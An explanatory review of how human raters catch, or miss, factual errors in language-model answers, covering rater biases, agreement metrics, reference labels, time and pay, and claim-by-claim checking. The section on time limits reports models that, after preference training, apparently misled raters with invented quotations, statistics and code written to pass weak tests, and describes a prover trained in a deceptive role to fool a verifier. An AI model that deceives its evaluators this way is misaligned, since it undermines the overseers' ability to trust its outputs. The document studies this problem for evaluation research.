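# Tools and procedures that help human raters catch factual errors in model outputs

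## How raters judge factual accuracy and how their misses are measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluent answers that sometimes contain false statements. Companies and researchers pay or recruit raters, from crowd workers to specialists such as physicians, to judge how good the answers are. Developers use the ratings to train models, to rank them, and to test model judges, which are language models that score or label other models' outputs. Testing a model judge, or validation, means comparing its verdicts with reference labels that the tester treats as correct. These labels, often called a gold standard, usually come from human raters. When raters overlook a factual error, they label a false statement as true, and a model judge that catches the error is scored as wrong.

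Researchers have tried to help raters find more errors by giving them more time and better pay, splitting answers into single claims, providing search results and quoted evidence, showing them critiques written by AI models, auditing earlier labels, and using expert panels. Comparing these methods requires some agreement on what a rater's task is and what counts as a miss.

### Preference and factuality

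Suppose someone asks two models who discovered penicillin. The first answers, "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at Guy's Hospital in London, when he noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it in a culture dish. He shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain." One detail is false, since Fleming worked at St Mary's Hospital. The second model gives an answer with no errors: "I believe it was Fleming, some time in the 1920s."

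In a preference task, the rater sees both answers and either picks the better one or gives each a score. Many people would reasonably pick the longer answer because it is far more informative. But their votes don't record whether they noticed the wrong hospital and forgave it or never saw the error.

In a factuality task, the rater decides whether an answer, or each sentence or claim in it, contains a false statement. This task has a correct verdict, and a rater who passes the longer answer has missed an error. To find it, the rater must question and look up the hospital's name and every other name and date, which the preference task does not require.

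### What preference ratings reward

Checking facts is slow, while the length and tone of an answer are visible at once, so a rater in a hurry has good reason to rely on them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave an early demonstration of how this affects ratings. The researchers assembled 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models of the time and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including false statements, refusals to answer and repetition. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using their own criteria. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the quality score from the errors, in which each error's weight is the number of points it takes off the score. Refusals lowered the score the most, and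 false statements lowered it by much less.

The error marks also had a weakness, because a bad overall impression of a text affected how raters judged its facts. As an attention check, the researchers slipped in texts written for a different request. Raters scored these below the neighbouring text over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced texts as factually worse, although the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms and answering the wrong question does not make a text less true.

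In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowd workers labelled 1,500 of the texts, and the authors checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the authors did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The authors found fewer false statements in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter, but the crowd workers reported more errors in them. Complex language did not significantly change how many errors the crowd workers reported. Perceived assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68, though it is unclear which influences the other, since good answers may also sound more assertive.

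Later studies found that length and citations also sway people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate, from a model's explanation, the probability that its answer was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were more confident in a right answer than a wrong one about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time.

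A more confident tone is not always more persuasive, however. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail and tone of answers for 304 participants. Detailed answers with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident answers strengthened or weakened convictions but reversed fewer of them.

People who say they value factual answers still tend to rate longer answers higher. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 model answers in late 2023. Before they began, participants rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average. Yet of the twelve text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored about 5.6 points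 higher on a 100-point scale, and participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

Search Arena, a public website where users compare models that search the web, showed a similar pattern for citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes from the site in *Search Arena* and found that users favoured longer answers and answers with more sources. For a sample of conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as supporting ones (regression coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). This result and that of Chen and colleagues are both correlations, and a longer answer may well be a better one. In Search Arena, the preference for longer answers was less than half as strong on simple factual look-ups as across all questions.

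Direct fact-checks of the responses voters choose are rarer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a very small one, in which 9 of the 12 responses that made factual claims contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the response with the most errors.

### Recall, precision and agreement

If 50 of 1,000 claims from model answers are false, and a rater flags 10 of those 50 with no false alarms, the rater has labelled 960 claims correctly (950 true and 10 false), an accuracy of 96%. A rater who flagged nothing would reach 95%. Foody (2023) explains in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that accuracy is biased towards the larger class and can be uninformative when the classes are very unequal in size.

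Error recall is the share of the errors present that a rater or judge flags, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain an error, here 10 out of 10, or 100%. Recall should be reported with precision, because anyone can reach full recall by flagging everything.

Studies with no independent truth to score against report agreement between raters instead, and raw agreement has the same defect as accuracy. Suppose another rater also finds 10 of the 50 false claims, with luck deciding which. On average two of the finds coincide, so the raters disagree about 16 claims and agree on 98.4% of the total. Yet two people who each flagged 10 of the 1,000 claims blindly would agree on 98.02%. Chance-corrected agreement removes this free portion. Its commonest form for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

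κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement that the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance. In the example kappa is 0.0038 / 0.0198, or about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea and also handles more than two raters, missing labels and graded scales.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges and found that 85% raw agreement with human preferences corresponded to a chance-corrected kappa of only about 0.48, partly because the raw figure excluded ties. Hosking and colleagues reported agreement of 0.64 on factual errors and 0.94 on refusals using Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, so these figures are not directly comparable with kappa.

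Two raters can agree perfectly without having searched thoroughly. If both find the same 10 false claims and miss the same 40, their kappa is 1, but their joint error recall is 20%.

### Where the truth comes from

Computing recall requires a count of all the errors present, including those the rater missed. Researchers get this count from more careful raters, planted errors, or adjudication.

To measure what raters miss, more careful raters label the same items again, with more knowledge or more time. Hosking and colleagues did this labelling themselves in the assertiveness experiment, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. If both the careful and the ordinary rater overlook an error, it is not counted, which makes the ordinary rater's recall look too high. If only the ordinary rater finds an error, it counts as a false alarm. Using experts does not remove these problems,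 because experts also disagree with each other. Foody cites disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in the reading of satellite images.

Planted errors are mistakes that an experimenter inserts into a text, for instance by changing St Mary's to Guy's in a correct answer. The experimenter therefore knows where each one is. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those that models make, and the text may also contain errors that nobody planted. Planting also changes how common errors are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which raters missed a smaller share of their targets, and raised more false alarms, as the targets became more common. The effect persisted when the researchers combined the verdicts of several raters. A test with an error in every other answer is therefore likely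 to overstate the share of errors that raters would catch in ordinary work that contains few.

Adjudication is a later review that settles disputed or suspected items. The researcher pools everything that any rater or model judge has flagged and asks a reviewer to decide each case. Cecil and Freedman (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Vote* for chatbot answers to medical questions and found that single raters had caught only about a fifth of the errors. Pooling catches many errors that one rater misses, but an error that nobody flagged may never reach a reviewer, so real recall can be even lower. Reviewers also disagree with each other. When two medical experts reviewed the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

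### Validating a model judge against imperfect labels

Researchers validate a model judge by running it on items with reference labels and measuring how well its verdicts match them. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, identify this as a test of convergent validity, a term from measurement theory for validating a new instrument by how well its results correlate with those of an accepted one. They object that the accepted instrument, human judgment, often has not been validated itself.

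Some tests measure only agreement between raters and don't use a correct answer. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) draw several human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset. The test is meant to show whether a model preserves the signal that human raters share. If the raters all miss the same error, a model that also misses it will agree with them more than one that catches it.

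For example, suppose we use the rater's 10 flags as the reference labels for the 1,000 claims and score three judges against them. The 40 errors the rater missed then count as true statements. None of the judges flags a claim that is actually true.

| Model judge | Real error recall | Measured recall | Measured precision | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: flags all 50 errors | 100% | 100% | 20% | 96% | 0.32 |
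| Weak: flags 10 errors, unrelated to the rater's | 20% | 20% | 20% | 98.4% | 0.19 |
| Weak: flags the same 10 errors as the rater | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Random rater error, from fatigue or luck, adds noise and makes the careful judge's precision look very low, since 40 of its 50 correct flags count as false alarms. But the careful judge still scores higher on recall and kappa than the weak judge whose misses are unrelated to the rater's. Raw agreement wrongly ranks the weak judge higher even here, because a judge that flags little easily agrees with a rater who flags little. Extra raters reduce this noise because each finds some of the errors the others missed.

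Systematic errors are different because raters can share them. If the rater and the weak judge both missed the 40 errors because the prose sounded confident, the weak judge would get a perfect score, and adding more raters with the same habit would only confirm it.

Medical statisticians know this problem from diagnostic tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96% when its errors are correlated with those of the reference test. Comparisons between two tests are less prone to this bias. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the difference between two tests' detection rates was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A comparison between the careful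 judge and the weak judge meets this condition, because only the weak judge copies the rater's misses.

Human misses seem to be partly systematic, as both the assertiveness experiment and the way people label whole texts suggest. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied summaries that had each received a single human verdict of faithful or unfaithful to the source. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence. On two of four datasets, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the strict rule with all five models. On the other two, this was true with three of the five. In one dataset, all five models marked at least one sentence as unsupported in 40% of the summaries that humans had judged faithful, and a manual check of a sample confirmed 22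 of 28 such sentences as errors. A judge that accepts summaries with an isolated error can therefore agree with these labels more often than one that applies the definition.

Model judges do not necessarily share human raters' tendencies, so each judge has to be tested. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, although humans tend to prefer long answers. Disagreement between humans and models does not show which side is wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a comparison in which human voters agreed with twelve unanimous model judges only 60.6% of the time. The judges may have shared a mistake, or the voters may have wanted something other than what the judges were measuring.

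The choice of reference labels can decide the outcome of a validation. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, ranked 5th of 21 on a benchmark of human preferences and 20th on one labelled for objective correctness, though the two benchmarks also contain different questions. In the medical study, Cecil and Freedman scored OpenAI's GPT-5 as a detector of factual errors. Its precision was 2% when the reference included only passages on which all the original raters agreed, and 90% once adjudicated passages were included. The 90% figure is harder to interpret because the adjudicators had read the AI-written comments before giving their final verdicts.

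## More time, better pay and practice

Raters may miss errors because they lack the time or incentive to look for them. Longer deadlines and better pay should help, and they require no new tools. However, the evidence that they help is limited, and much of it comes from tasks other than fact-checking.

### What raters skip when time is short

To find the wrong hospital in the penicillin answer, a rater has to read the answer, pick out the hospital as something that might be false, look it up, and compare the result with the answer. A rater can't reach a verdict without reading at least part of the answer, but can skip the search and the comparison without anyone noticing. Those two steps are also the slow ones, so a rater short of time is likely to skip them first. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues,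 2022) provides indirect support, citing earlier findings that people under time pressure search for less information and process it less systematically.

In one experiment, 760 people in the United States judged whether news headlines were true, and about half of them had only six seconds per headline. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. The difference is small, but more time helps only if raters use it, and the people without a limit probably took little extra time. In a pilot with no deadline, the median response took 6.9 seconds, which is hardly enough to look anything up.

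A tight time limit also affects how well people take in what they read. For two weeks, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent news items to 110 people's phones. A language model had added false details to some of the items. On a random half of occasions, participants had seven seconds to read the item but could then take as long as they liked to judge it. The limit made false items seem more accurate and left ratings of true items almost unchanged, narrowing the gap between the two by about a quarter. Unlimited time to judge the items did not make up for details that participants had missed while reading.

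Searching online does not always help either. In the experiments in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, giving people the full article and its source improved their judgment, but encouraging them to search online increased their belief in both true and false stories.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters with a few minutes per item accept wrong answers. They suspected that preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches models to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. In this training, developers tune a model towards answers that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, score highly.

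In the reading task, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which would take most adults about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

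The researchers took the correct answers for the reading task from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests in the dataset, 34 on average. Raters judged outputs for 250 questions in each task. The outputs came from before and after preference training, and raters didn't know which were which.

For reading, the researchers tried two training signals: a model that imitated human verdicts on arguments, and one that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the raters' performance considerably. In the table, accuracy is 100% minus the error rate that Wen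 and colleagues report. False acceptance is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, so error recall is 100% minus that figure.

| Task and training signal | Time limit | Rater accuracy, before → after training | False acceptance, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on arguments | 3 minutes | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 3 minutes | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
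| Programming, two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters missed 30 to 47% of wrong outputs even before the training. After it, they did worse than chance in the first reading condition.

The outputs became harder to check after the models were trained, and the decline was not caused by raters making less effort. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after, and on the programs they spent slightly longer afterwards (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and statistics, which raters often took as proof. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters could not follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the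 tests in the dataset.

No group of raters judged the same outputs without a time limit, so the study does not show how much a longer limit would have helped. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also dispute the study's claim about training. They examined the code and found that the reading model was given only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training, usually too little to answer the question. The model that scored its arguments was not given the passage at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

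When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages and a newer model, correctness rose along with the reward. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, describes this result and includes a reply from the original authors, who defend cutting texts short as common practice and withholding the passage as a way to imitate judges who have no time to read it.

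Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Their objection weakens the claim that ordinary preference training produces misleading models, but the raters did accept those wrong answers, whatever made the answers persuasive. The reading model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often raters miss errors by today's models.

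### Forty-five seconds for a maths problem

How much a rater can check in a fixed time also depends on how the answer is written. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Seventy-five raters made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and were told to guess from what they had read if time ran out. Of the four steps, these conditions ruled out searching and could cut reading short.

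The researchers first trained a model only to reach correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and raters judged them more slowly and less accurately. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, reports that raters made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

The researchers then tried training a model to write solutions that were easier to check. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded in a helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a deceptive role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained again on the new solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeated. Over successive rounds, raters judged the helpful solutions more accurately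 and more quickly under the same 45-second limit.

In a pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, ten raters with a minute per solution seemed to get worse at judging the deceptive solutions. But the pilot was flawed because the raters saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their scores. To avoid this in the main experiment, the researchers shuffled the solutions and capped each rater's work at four hours.

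The model trained for checkability wrote solutions that were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid this by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form.

### Does more time or money find more errors?

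Neither Wen nor Kirchner varied the time limit in a controlled way. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) comes closer. Its participants chose between two answers to a hard question about a passage, and in some conditions they also saw extracts and written arguments for each answer. Some complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half the questions in the next round, which increased accuracy only very slightly. They then tried 120 seconds. The longer limits helped most when participants had only the passage, and less when they also had arguments to read. All these limits are short, so ten or twenty minutes could still produce a larger gain.

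Studies of other labelling work also find a weak link between time and quality. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), 674 crowd workers answered questions about what happened in short videos. The time a worker spent correlated at 0.227 with recall (the share of the things present that the worker reported) and at only 0.036 with precision. Extra time may help workers notice things they would miss in a quick look, but the effect is small. The workers also chose their own pace, and a slow worker may be careful, confused or away from the desk. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) reports that workers who finish unusually fast or unusually slowly are typically less accurate.

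Time limits do little harm on some tasks. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), crowd workers labelled images with good accuracy even though they saw them only briefly. This may not hold for fact-checking, because a rater can recognise a dog at a glance but usually has to look up a date to verify it.

The evidence on pay is more encouraging, but it too comes mostly from images and short texts. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) tested clear rules and financial incentives on 307 people labelling images. Both improved the labels and made the work take longer. In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016), 1,135 crowd workers labelled the emotions in tweets under differently worded bonus schemes. The wording made no significant difference on easy tweets but affected agreement between workers on difficult ones. Agreement between workers is a poor measure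 of the share of errors they catch, and the "correct" labels here came from pooling the workers' own answers. A bonus for agreeing with other raters may even discourage a rater from reporting an error that few others would notice.

Bonuses for correct verdicts do not eliminate misses. Sultan and colleagues paid raters for every headline they judged correctly, with and without the time limit. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programs, they paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. Their raters still approved many faulty outputs. Neither study had a comparison group on flat pay, so the bonuses may have helped by an unknown amount.

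An experiment on bonuses has to separate the effect of the amount paid from the effect of the condition attached to it. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) has a suitable design. Workers looked for small differences between pairs of images, and some could earn an extra dollar by getting 80% of the pairs right, while others received the same total whatever their score. A version for factual errors would use planted errors and report recall, precision and time separately, to show whether a bonus makes raters check better or only work longer.

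Employers also use hidden test items and trial tasks, mainly to decide whom to keep. Wen and colleagues gave each rater a trial of ten items, then kept 35 of 45 for reading and 10 of 20 for programming. Screening removes careless people, but it doesn't give the remaining raters more time. Passing an attention check also doesn't prove that a rater checks facts carefully, as Hosking and colleagues' raters showed. Later audits of well-paid specialists' labels have shown that even they miss errors.

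Practice probably helps too. *Much Ado About Time* notes that workers improved as they became familiar with the task, though it does not test this separately.

### How long commercial raters get

Companies seldom publish how much time they allow raters, so the available figures come from journalism. These figures describe working conditions and don't measure how well people rate.

Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that some workers who reviewed the chatbot's answers earned as little as $14 an hour. According to documents Bloomberg saw, they sometimes had only three minutes to audit an answer, which could be about subjects such as medication doses or state laws. The penicillin answer contains about eight details that could be wrong, so a rater with three minutes would have about 22 seconds to read and check each one.

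The instructions did not require thorough checking either. According to Alba, the guidelines told raters to look for misleading content using their own knowledge or a "quick web search", and said they did not need to do a "rigorous fact check" to judge helpfulness. One example answer gave the wrong release year for a Michael Jackson film, and the guidelines called the mistake minor in context. A rater who followed them could notice the error and still give the answer a good rating, even with more time. Google responded that some of these workers may have been rating tone and presentation, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. It also disputed workers' claims that an automatic system flagged them for being slow.

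Other projects allow far more time. In 2025, one worker initially had up to three hours for some tasks, according to the worker's account in The Spinoff, a New Zealand online magazine. But the worker had to find an image and write several questions about it with ideal answers, so most of that time went on writing.

### One long check or five short ones

Developers with a fixed budget can pay for one careful check of each answer or several quick ones. Many prefer several quick checks because a majority vote seems safer than one person's opinion. The example below compares the two options using invented numbers.

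Suppose the budget covers 15 minutes of rater time per answer, and 100 of the answers contain one error each. Fifty of the errors are easy to catch, and fifty are hard because finding them takes a search. A rater with three minutes catches 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. The 20% is about the rate that Cecil and Freedman found for single raters of medical answers. A rater with 15 minutes catches 90% of the easy errors and 60% of the hard ones. Any single check, short or long, wrongly flags 10% of the answers that contain no error.

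If each of five raters independently catches an error with probability p, the chance that at least three of them do so is:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For easy errors, where p is 0.8, this gives 94%. For hard ones, where p is 0.2, it gives 6%.

| Procedure | Easy errors found (of 50) | Hard errors found (of 50) | Error recall | Error-free answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 3-minute check | 40 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
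| Five 3-minute checks, majority vote | 47 | 3 | 50% | 1% |
| One 15-minute check | 45 | 30 | 75% | 10% |

The vote takes five times as much rater time as a single short check and finds the same number of errors, because it catches seven more easy ones but seven fewer hard ones. Its benefit is fewer false alarms. The long check finds more errors here, and would still do so under a much less generous assumption than 60%, since it only has to beat a single short check. Experiments on time have not established whether 15 minutes of checking produces such a gain.

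Adding raters to a majority vote pushes its chance of catching an error towards 100% if more than half of raters would catch the error on their own, and towards zero if fewer than half would. With 25 raters instead of five, the vote would catch about one in 2,700 hard errors.

The developer could instead send every answer that any of the five raters flagged to a reviewer. The reviewer would then see 84 of the 100 errors, along with 41% of the error-free answers, and the reviewer's time would be an extra cost beyond the budget. The figure of 84 assumes that raters miss different errors. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* raises the possibility that people under a time limit use the same shortcuts and give the same wrong answer.

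The missed errors are also difficult to spot in the finished labels because the raters seem to agree. Even with independent raters, about 74% of the hard errors in the illustration would receive at least four of five votes for "no error". If a tester hoping for cleaner reference labels kept only items with strong agreement, most of these mislabelled answers would remain.

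## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked one by one

Even with plenty of time, a rater who checks a whole answer chooses which details to question and may pass over a plausible one, such as the name of a hospital. To prevent this, a language model, or less often a person, first splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. The rater must then give a verdict on every claim, including those that look correct.

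### The procedure on a two-sentence biography

Suppose a model writes: "Alexander Fleming was a Scottish scientist who discovered penicillin in 1928 at Guy's Hospital in London. An inspiration to generations of doctors, he shared the 1945 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain."

The first step is to split the text into atomic claims. The second is to make each claim understandable alone, here by replacing "he" with Fleming's name, since nobody can look up "he shared the prize with Ernst Chain". The third is to drop claims that nobody can check, such as the claim that Fleming inspired generations of doctors, which is a matter of opinion. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models answer questions about the news, first had a model extract too many claims, then kept only those that made sense alone, were specific enough to verify,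 contained a single assertion and preserved the meaning of the answer.

In the fourth step, the rater looks up each remaining claim and labels it.

| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Alexander Fleming was Scottish. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming was a scientist. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. | Supported |
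| Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin at Guy's Hospital. | Not supported |
| Guy's Hospital is in London. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming won the 1945 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming shared that prize with Howard Florey. | Supported |
| Alexander Fleming shared that prize with Ernst Chain. | Supported |

The last step combines the labels, usually into the answer's factual precision:

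factual precision = supported claims / checked claims = 8 / 9, or about 89%

This figure measures the answer's precision, not the rater's. A rater who misses the hospital error gives the answer a factual precision of 100%, so the score's accuracy depends on the rater's error recall.

The results also depend on the rule for labelling claims. In FActScore, the best-known version of this procedure, a claim counts as not supported if Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Wilde and colleagues told their raters to mark a claim false only when clear evidence contradicted it, so doubtful claims counted as true.

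Besides factual precision, the labels can be combined with a strict rule or a majority rule. The Fleming biography fails under a strict rule, which counts an answer as containing an error if any claim is false, but easily passes under a majority rule. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of automatic fact-checking, describes its method with the majority rule in one place and a strict rule in another. The choice can change the result a great deal. When Wilde and colleagues' model judge checked Claude Opus 4.7, it marked 4.3% of the claims as false, but 41.1% of the responses contained at least one such claim.

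A strict rule also leads to more false alarms. If a rater wrongly flags 2% of true claims, independently for each claim, about half of error-free answers with 34 claims will fail.

### What raters did in FActScore and LongEval

Two studies from 2023 shaped how researchers collect claim-level ratings. The models they tested are obsolete, but later work still uses the studies' procedures and, in FActScore's case, the labels.

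In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, one of the three, also split the biographies into claims. Human raters corrected the splits, dividing 18% of the claims further and merging 34%. A second group of raters then labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The second group were freelancers who advertised fact-checking as a skill, passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour.

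The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, and labelling each biography cost $4. At those wages, $4 buys 10 to 16 minutes, or roughly 17 to 28 seconds per claim. Google's contractors had a similar amount of time on their shortest tasks, 22 seconds per detail. However, the FActScore raters saved time by checking three biographies of the same person together.

Labeling each claim separately showed differences that a single verdict on the whole answer would have hidden. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so nearly every biography would have failed under a strict verdict, whether it was mostly correct or mostly invented. On the new measure, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%.

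These scores depend on how the researchers treated irrelevant claims. Raters applied this label to text unrelated to the person and to claims that only elaborated on an unsupported one, such as "Guy's Hospital is in London." The published percentages include irrelevant claims in the denominator. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85%.

Two raters labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. Min and colleagues examined the disagreements and judged that about 70% concerned debatable claims and 21% were mistakes. One debatable claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. He was labelled an inventor in the title of his Wikipedia page, but someone else had invented the metal detector decades before he patented his.

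An overall score can be accurate even when individual claims are labelled wrongly, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in the total. Min and colleagues calculated that random labelling would give InstructGPT a score of 50%, only 7.5 points away from the score based on human labels. A tester who wants reference labels for single claims also needs to measure error recall and precision.

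*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared claim-level and whole-text rating on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three people rated each summary as a whole, from 1 to 100 for stories and from 0 to 5 for articles. The researchers also split the summaries into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation, and three other people decided whether the source supported each clause. A summary's claim-level score was the share of its clauses that the source supported.

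| Summaries | Spread between raters, whole-text scores | Spread between raters, clause-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The spread is the standard deviation in points on a 100-point scale. Clause-based scores varied less in every case, but some of the reduction comes from averaging many verdicts, which partly cancels out random mistakes. The spread is also small when all raters miss the same error. Chance-corrected agreement between the three raters on single clauses was 0.74 for stories and 0.53 for biomedical articles. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so clause-level labels mainly add certainty for a tester who only wants a ranking.

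Labelling the clauses took a lot of work. In a separate test on story summaries, raters needed a median of 41 seconds per clause, and almost two minutes for each of the first five while they got to know the source. To save money, Krishna and colleagues suggest labelling a random half of the clauses, which ranked summaries similarly (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89) but increased the spread by 30 to 40%. They concede that this may work badly for summaries with very few errors. If only one clause is false, a random half will miss it half the time.

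### When model judges and raters disagree about a claim

Splitting also lets researchers compare human and model judges claim by claim. The best-known comparison involves SAFE, a system Jerry Wei and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into claims, rewrite each claim to stand alone, decide whether it is relevant, and check it with Google searches.

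Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on 16,011 claims that the FActScore raters had labelled. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, SAFE and the raters gave the same label to 72% of them. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, the raters in 19 and neither in 5. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the raters.

Wei and colleagues judged these 100 cases themselves using Google Search, while the original raters had been limited to Wikipedia. A rater who correctly reported that Wikipedia did not support a claim could therefore be counted as wrong if Wei and colleagues found support elsewhere. Min and colleagues had already measured this effect. They searched the whole web for 30 claims about little-known people that their raters had marked as unsupported, and found that three were true.

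Other human errors were oversights. The Decoder reports that the SAFE researchers blamed people's reliance on memory and subjective judgment. The FActScore data suggests that raters often did not look beyond the subject's own Wikipedia page. One rater rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia mentions only on the newspaper's page. Another overlooked a cricketer's batting style because it appeared in a table on the national team's page.

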